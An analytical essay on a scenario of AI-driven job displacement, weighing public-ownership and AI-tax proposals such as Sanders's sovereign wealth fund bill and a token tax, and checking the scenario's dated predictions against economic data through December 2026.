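The tax would cover only a small part of the cost, so the government would have to borrow most of the money. In the note's example, a company cuts its payroll by $30 million and raises its AI spending to $20 million. A 10% tax on that spending would raise $2 million, or less than 7 cents for each dollar of lost pay. Replacing half of the lost pay would require a 75% tax.

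The second law, the "Shared AI Prosperity Act", is more radical. It would give the public a claim on the returns from AI and pay dividends to households. Citrini Research describes this claim as something between a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and a royalty (a regular payment for the use of something, such as a song or an oil field). A royalty on AI output would bring in money at once, whether or not the company made a profit. Shares held by a fund would bring in money only when the company distributed profits or the fund sold some of them, but they could rise in value.

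Citrini doesn't say how large the dividend would be. Suppose the public receives 10% of the income that moves to owners in the scenario. With a GDP of $28 trillion, a shift of ten percentage points is $2.8 trillion a year, so the public would receive $280 billion. That is roughly $2,150 for each of about 130 million households, if it is divided equally. The product manager who lost $135,000 a year and now drives for Uber would receive the same amount as a neighbor who kept a full salary.

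If the government instead divided the $280 billion among ten million displaced workers, each would get $28,000. Targeted payments do more for people who lose their jobs, but officials have to decide who lost a job because of AI. A dividend for everyone avoids that decision and reaches graduates who never found a first job.

### Would a real government act sooner?

*Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, a long reply on the forum LessWrong, answers the fall in tax revenue with "who cares?" It argues that if production is booming, the government can send people money now and fix the tax code later. Similar payments during the pandemic pushed up prices because the country was producing less, so people had more money to spend on fewer goods. In the scenario prices are falling, which leaves more room to print money. The reply also argues that voters will get their checks if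 they have enough control over the government, and that a windfall tax is unnecessary.

In the comments on Citrini and Shah's essay, some readers objected that profits from AI would be harder to tax than wages, since companies could move them to tax havens. One comment described taxing capital income as "a relatively normal policy" that still requires political will and a government able to collect the money.

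Imas, who also expects political pressure to bring help before the economy shrinks, would set up a sovereign wealth fund and forbid people to sell their stakes. Otherwise some would sell because of an emergency or a scam and end up with neither wages nor capital. Imas prefers a fund to a tax on AI companies because a fund wouldn't discourage investment. That depends on how the fund gets its shares. Investors lose nothing if it buys them at the market price, but if it takes them, investors will expect to earn less from the next company they finance.

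In March 2020 Congress agreed on about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks, so it can act much faster than it does in the note. But the cause of the 2020 slump was obvious, and most people expected the slump to be temporary. If layoffs came gradually and economists disagreed about whether AI was responsible, Congress might well take longer to act, especially if the proposal were a permanent tax or fund.

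### Half of the large AI companies

A real proposal for public ownership followed within four months. On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would make large AI companies issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%.

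The idea came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed about their paper in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law*, they proposed that the most important AI firms pay a new tax in stock. Polcz and Bearer-Friend later wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that Sanders had taken up their framework. A company can pay in stock even if it has no profit or spare cash, and officials don't have to decide which profits are abnormal, as they would for a windfall tax.

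They would still have to decide which companies count. The U.S. Senate text covers businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and other hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company would owe nothing until those receipts passed $200 million, and then it would owe half its shares. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business and give the public half of that part.

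Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 per person. That is $350 billion in total, about $2,700 per household. If the recipients spend 90 cents of each dollar and the owners would have spent 40 cents, the dividend raises consumption by $175 billion a year, only an eighth of the $1.4 trillion lost to the ten-point shift in income.

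It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, and many fast-growing companies reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. The fund could use its votes to press for dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay a total of $700 billion, since the owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount.

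Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lose value. But the public would bear half of any fall in the value of the shares. If AI shares fell by 38%, as the S&P 500 does in the scenario, the payout would drop from $350 billion to $217 billion, probably when people needed it most. The bill cites as a model Alaska's oil fund, whose yearly dividend has also varied widely, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

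Although Sanders's office calls the levy a one-time tax, a company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones to investors or employees. Suppose the fund and the private owners each hold half of a $100 billion company, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It has to give the fund as many new shares as it sells, so the fund still owns half of the company, which is now worth $110 billion, and its stake rises to $55 billion. The new investors want shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. A company that needed a lot of outside money would be much more reluctant to raise it.

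A seven-member commission would also vote the fund's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards, whose goals would include worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profit. The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, warned in *An End to AI Competition* that government directors would create "a perverse set of incentives" and slow innovation. The directors would have limited influence over layoffs, because most layoffs in the note happen at the AI companies' customers, and the fund would own no shares in a bank or retailer that replaced its staff.

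Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill appears to have made no progress by early December. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal has no separate bill, so its prospects in Congress depend on Sanders's.

### OpenAI's 5%

President Trump also wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that in early June Trump planned to discuss the idea with AI companies, though no legal mechanism for it existed. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea.

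OpenAI published its own plan for a "public wealth fund" in April, according to the Miami Herald. In July it was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake (The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026)). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described a donated stake of 1–5% that would start the fund without taxpayer money. No agreement seems to have followed.

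The table compares possible dividends if the funds pay out 5% a year. It uses Sanders's estimate that a 50% stake in the large AI companies is worth $7 trillion.

| The public's claim | Yearly payout | Per household |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the income that moves to owners in the note | $280 billion | $2,150 |
| 50% of the large AI companies | $350 billion | $2,700 |
| 5% of the same companies | $35 billion | $270 |
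| 5% of OpenAI, valued at $850 billion | $2.1 billion | $16 |

OpenAI's donation would therefore add almost nothing to household spending unless the company became many times more valuable or other companies joined in. Polcz and Bearer-Friend call the voluntary approach a mistake and prefer a tax. A donor can decide how much to give and on what terms, and may expect favorable treatment in return. But a donation doesn't require tax legislation and is less likely to frighten investors.

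The government already receives part of these companies' profits through taxes on business income, which Dynan and colleagues describe as an implicit ownership stake. At the current corporate rate of 21%, that stake is larger than 5%, at least for a company that makes a taxable profit.

### A token tax to pay for jobs

The closest real counterpart to the note's compute tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which the Texas Democrat Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI, whichever would raise more money. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is 5% or lower, and rise with unemployment.

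Casar argued that such a tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. In The New York Times' *The A.I. Token Tax*, he said revenue serves as a second measure in case companies redefine a token to avoid the tax. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company using the model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). This would close one gap in a tax on AI providers, but officials would have to establish why a company had installed the model.

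The money would create public jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar told the *Times* that he found a small universal income "dystopic" and that Americans want to work. A survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite gives this view some support. Asked about a future in which machines do almost all paid work, 39% ranked a guaranteed job program first, and 31% ranked a monthly payment to every adult first. Dynan and colleagues think personal care would suit such a program better than construction, which needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s.

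At its starting rate, the tax would pay for few jobs. If the taxed companies sold $200 billion of AI a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 120,000 jobs at $50,000 each. To employ the nine million or more additional people out of work in Citrini's scenario, the government would need at least $450 billion, more than the companies' total sales. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, proposed a program of about $50 billion a year funded by a token tax, as he explained in *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (Krugman, 2026). A 3% tax would require almost $1.7 trillion in sales to raise that much. Both plans could help in a mild downturn, but a slump like the one in the note would again require heavy borrowing.

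The House referred Casar's bill to its committees on education and the workforce and on taxation. It doesn't appear to have advanced since.

### Party lines in the note and in Washington

In the note, the right calls transfers Marxism and warns that taxing compute would help China. The left fears that AI companies would help write the tax and turn it to their advantage. In reality, the right was less predictable, since a Republican president favored public ownership of AI companies. Members of both parties also worked together on smaller measures. Osmonbekov lists a Senate bill to track layoffs caused by AI and a House proposal for a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee a company trains in AI.

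The bills to tax AI companies came mainly from Democrats and Sanders, so the split over taxes was closer to what Citrini imagined. Krugman also raised the argument about China with Khanna, who replied that Chinese courts were restricting layoffs caused by AI, and that America should compete by making safer products with better privacy. Neither point shows that American companies' costs would stay competitive under a token tax, although a tax of 2–3% would probably have only a small effect on them.

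Citrini's prediction about the left was more accurate. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June, LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supported the equity tax but warned that the industry might co-opt the idea. Some AI executives accepted the principle of a tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from using AI models and redistribute it, while acknowledging that this was against his financial interest.

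Hardly anyone connected these proposals with the note. The blog post *OpenAI Wants to Give Everyone a Stake in AI* is an exception. It matches OpenAI's wealth fund to the note's "Shared AI Prosperity Act" and treats OpenAI's plan for automatic benefits as evidence that the company finds the displacement spiral plausible. This inference is weak because a company might propose such benefits to improve its reputation or to prepare for ordinary layoffs. Sanders's bill cites Alaska, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk among its reasons, and Casar's office cites Amodei's warnings about unemployment, but neither gives Citrini as a reason.

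Similar ideas were circulating before Citrini published its note. In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund to help with the disruption they cause. According to Free Press Journal, by July 2026 OpenAI had been discussing its donation with White House officials for more than a year, so those talks began well before the note.

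## The scenario's dated events compared with the record to December 2026

Citrini Research dated most of the events in its scenario, and about ten of them were due by early December 2026. By then, share prices had risen almost as much as in the scenario, but the job market had not weakened in the way the displacement spiral requires.

### Events due by the end of 2026

In the note, "the Nasdaq" passes 30,000 by October, but Citrini doesn't say which Nasdaq index it means. News reports usually mean the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every share listed on the exchange. The Composite stood at about 22,900 on the Friday before the note came out, so it needed to rise 31% to reach 30,000, about twice the rise the S&P 500 needed to reach 8,000. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, is higher and fits the scenario better. It was at about 29,600 on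 28 October, according to market data in 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). The Next Web reported that the Composite fell to 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October record, so that record was only about 27,600.

ServiceNow published its third-quarter results in late October, as in Citrini's scenario. Citrini imagined that growth in the yearly value of new contracts would slow from 23% to 14%. Investors worried instead about the revenue that existing contracts will bring in over the next 12 months. That revenue grew 21% at constant exchange rates, and the company forecast 18.5% growth for the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026).

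That slowdown looks much smaller than Citrini's, but new contracts add to a large stock of old ones. Suppose a company has contracts worth $120 million a year, including $20 million signed in the past year. If it signs 23% more this year ($24.6 million), the total grows by 20.5%. If it signs 14% more ($22.8 million), the total grows by 19%. A slowdown like the one in Citrini's note would therefore take only 1.5 points off total growth, less than the 2.5 points that ServiceNow forecast. Acquisitions and the timing of renewals also affect ServiceNow's figure, so its new business may have slowed less than this comparison suggests.

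ServiceNow's shares fell further than in Citrini's note (24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026)), partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Profit missed forecasts because ServiceNow earned less interest and had borrowed to buy the security company Armis, according to TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Revenue still grew 20.5%, and management raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.70 billion.

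ServiceNow cut a smaller share of its staff than the scenario's 15%, which would have been about 4,400 of the 29,187 people it employed at the end of 2025. People Matters (2026) reported that the company cut a "low single-digit" percentage over several months and planned to end the year with as many people as it had at the start. Salesforce Ben (2026) put the workforce at about 30,000 around the time of the cuts, so the company would have to shrink by about 800 to meet that plan.

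Even so, the company's revenue grew by a fifth in a year when it planned no growth in staff. Acquisitions probably account for some of that revenue. But Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, partly credits AI for the smaller workforce and reports that chief executive Bill McDermott expects 2.5 agents for every human soon. Companies that grow without hiring can reduce white-collar employment without announcing mass layoffs.

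Citrini's figure of 5.5 million job openings could refer to August or October, because the Labor Department's October report covers August and its October figure comes out in December, but it matches neither month. Openings stood at 7.7 million in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, puts the October rate at 4.6% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, the highest since May 2024. The rate's recent low was 4%, in December 2025, which is still above the rate of about 3.3% that 5.5 million openings would represent.

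Citrini also supposed there would be 1.7 unemployed people for each job opening. With 5.5 million openings, that means about 9.4 million unemployed. The actual number in November was 6.9 million, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Citrini gives no unemployment rate for October 2026, but its other figures imply about 5.4%.

The last event due was the start of a fall in the ten-year Treasury yield, the interest rate on the government's ten-year bonds. In the note, the yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months as investors foresee weaker consumer spending. Conditions in early December made that unlikely. Inflation was 3.7% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), and economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026).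 This evidence is indirect, because the ten-year yield can fall while the Fed raises short-term rates if investors expect a recession.

| Event in the note | Date in the note | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close to 8,000 | October 2026 | About 7,730 on 28 October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 | October 2026 | Nasdaq-100 at about 29,600 on 28 October; Composite's record about 27,600 | 24/7 Wall St.; The Next Web |
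| Growth in ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23% to 14% | October 2026 | Growth in contracted revenue forecast to slow from 21% to 18.5% | EconoTimes |
| ServiceNow shares fall 18% | October 2026 | Down 26.5% on 29 October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff | October 2026 | A "low single-digit" percentage | People Matters |
| Job openings below 5.5 million | October 2026 | 7.7 million | ABC News |
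| 1.7 unemployed people per opening | October 2026 | About 0.9 | Money Tracker Daily; ABC News |
| Postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting | November–December 2026 | Openings in finance and professional services rose in October | Irwin |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | 2026 | Pay up 3.0% in a year, prices up 3.7% | Rainey |
| Ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% | From October 2026 | Economists still expected a rate rise in December | Global News |

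### Events not yet due

Most of the note's dramatic events come later.

| Date in the note | Event |
|---|---|
| About February 2027 | The ten-year Treasury yield reaches 3.2%; professionals who still have jobs start to save more |
| March 2027 | The median American uses 400,000 tokens a day |
| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt; Mastercard reports slower growth in purchases |
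| Second quarter of 2027 | The United States is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New jobless claims reach 487,000 and the S&P 500 falls 6% in a week; software loans begin to default |
| November 2027 | Markets crash, and the Fed holds an emergency meeting |
| First quarter of 2028 | India begins preliminary talks with the IMF |
| May 2028 | Protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI |
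| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and house prices are down 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin |

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month to meet the last of these dates. If the labor force stayed the same size, the number of unemployed people would grow by more than half a million each month for a year and a half.

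### White-collar jobs

In February, Citadel Securities took the 11% rise in job postings for software engineers and the stable daily use of AI at work as signs that AI was not about to displace office workers. It reasoned that daily use should be rising sharply if displacement were imminent. It also thought data-center construction was already increasing hiring in the building trades.

Later figures on job openings support Citadel. Between September and October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which include computer consultants, lawyers and accountants. Total openings rose by 214,000, so openings in all other industries combined fell. Citrini imagined the opposite, with white-collar openings collapsing while construction and healthcare held up. But Irwin also reports that the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, so employers were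 advertising more jobs without yet filling more.

AI use at work also remained limited, at about 4–6% of working hours in the studies that Meng and Chen reviewed. The share of hours is a better measure than the number of daily users, which includes people who ask a chatbot one question a day. But neither measure captures agents that work without a human user, which are the ones that replace people in the note.

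By 11 August, technology companies had laid off more people than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026). Salesforce Ben cites a count of 124,380 people at 247 companies for part of the year. But American employers normally lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers each month, or roughly 1.6 million people, which is more than ten times that count. The monthly rate was near its historic low in October.

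Unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel replied to the note and had fallen to 4.0% by November, partly because people stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by a million people over the year. If all of them had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would have been about 4.6%, still well below the 5.4% the note implied.

Citrini's argument gets more support from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

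If half of the roughly 160 million American jobs are white-collar, as Citrini says, the shortfall is about 2% of white-collar jobs. Citrini expects a job loss of that size to reduce discretionary spending by 3–4%. But a graduate who never gets a $180,000 job doesn't have to cut back like a manager who loses one, and has no mortgage that depended on the salary. Missing hires therefore slow the growth of spending over several years rather than causing the sudden fall that layoffs can.

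The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. White-collar employment began to fall more than two years before the improvement in coding tools that starts Citrini's scenario. The size of the gap depends on assuming that hiring would have followed its pre-pandemic trend.

The employment studies that Meng and Chen reviewed also cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. AI saved at most about 2% of working time, equivalent to roughly 3 million jobs, so it could in principle explain all 1.5 million missing jobs.

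### Spending and output

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Over the three months to November, payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month, or about 0.35% a year. At that pace of job growth, nearly all growth in output has to come from more output per worker. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, said the economy was still growing and that productivity "takes up more of the slack".

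Economists quoted by Rainey disagreed about what the slow hiring meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics argued that most people who wanted a job already had one, so companies couldn't find more workers. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw an economy with little hiring or firing, and pointed out that wages were growing at their slowest pace in over five years.

In the displacement spiral, companies lack customers, so they would advertise fewer jobs, unemployment would rise, and inflation would probably slow. Instead, openings rose and unemployment fell, while inflation was well above the Fed's 2% target. This fits Weinberg's explanation better than Citrini's, although a shortage of workers should also push wages up.

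Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, which is closer to what Citrini describes, because professionals who fear for their jobs can easily give up restaurants and vacations. But these monthly figures are unreliable. In the November report, the government cut its figure for new jobs in September from 60,000 to 3,000.

Real wages fell, as in the note. The average private-sector worker earned $38.10 an hour in November, about 26 cents less than needed to keep up with prices over the previous year, or $9 less for an average week. Citrini expected displaced professionals to push down other people's pay. Slow wage growth is consistent with that, but real wages would have risen if inflation had been 2%. In February, Citadel Securities expected investment in AI to raise inflation in the near term, and higher oil prices during the war with Iran may have added to it.

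The labor share also fell, though much more slowly than in the scenario. The official measure dropped by roughly 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labor's share of GDP falls by 2.5 points a year in the scenario. The actual drop was still more than five times the average annual decline since the early 1950s, but the figures are subject to revision and one year may not be typical.

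Fortune reported in June that consumer spending was still growing, but only among the top fifth of earners. The high earners whose cutbacks cause the recession in the scenario were so far keeping the economy going. This fits the boom in the first part of the scenario, but it also fits an ordinary rise in share prices that made wealthy people feel able to spend more.

AI investment had contributed less to the economy than its size suggested. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the effect of the stock-market boom. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In Citrini's note, by contrast, output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s.

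Furman's estimates weaken one argument made by the note's critics, that investment would replace the spending of laid-off workers. In the earlier example, a ten-point fall in the labor share left a gap in consumption of 5% of GDP, about eight times what the AI boom had added. If the labor share fell that fast, building data centers would replace little of the lost spending. But the small productivity gains also give less reason to expect such a fall by 2028.

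### How much the matches and misses prove

Some of the note's correct details have no bearing on its argument. For example, Kevin Warsh is Fed chair in the scenario's emergency meeting of November 2027, and he had become chair by December 2026. But President Trump had announced his choice of Warsh about three weeks before the note came out, and the appointment doesn't make a crash in private credit any more likely.

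The stock market's rise is more relevant, but it is only the first of many steps leading to the slump. If the slump requires five developments, each with a 70% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five is 0.70⁵, or about 17%. Once the first has happened, the chance of the other four is still only 24%. ServiceNow's share price adds little evidence for a different reason. In the note, it falls because clients cancel licenses and new contracts slow, but in reality acquisition costs and lower interest income also reduced the company's profit.

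A match is also weak evidence if it would probably have happened anyway. Suppose an investor gave the scenario a 10% chance in February, the lower end of van Geelen's estimate. If the scenario is right, there is a 90% chance that the S&P 500 will be near 8,000 by October. If it is wrong, there is still a 50% chance, because many investors expected a boom without a crash. After seeing the index near 8,000, the investor should raise the 10% to

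0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 17%.

The investor then learns that job openings haven't collapsed. The chance of that was 95% if the scenario is wrong, but might be 30% if the scenario is right and running a little late. The same calculation lowers the probability that the scenario is right from 17% to 6%, below the starting point. These percentages are illustrative, but openings should count for more than share prices because a collapse in openings is much harder to explain without the displacement spiral.

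The lack of a recession in 2026 barely changes the odds that the scenario is right, because both Citrini and its critics would have predicted a healthy economy that year. Citrini expected record profits and strong growth in 2026, with savings hiding the damage to spending for two or three quarters. But savings would not explain an absence of job losses, and in the note the job market is already much weaker by October 2026.

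A defender could argue that the events will still happen in the order Citrini described, but later. With a one-year delay, job openings would fall below 5.5 million by October 2027 and the recession would begin by the second quarter of 2028. Postponing the dates once is reasonable, since few forecasts of new technology get the year right. But if defenders postponed them every time the layoffs didn't happen, no evidence could count against the scenario.

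In the scenario's original timeline, real GDP has fallen for two consecutive quarters by the second quarter of 2027, so the decline must start no later than the first quarter. The first official estimate for that quarter should come out around the end of April 2027.
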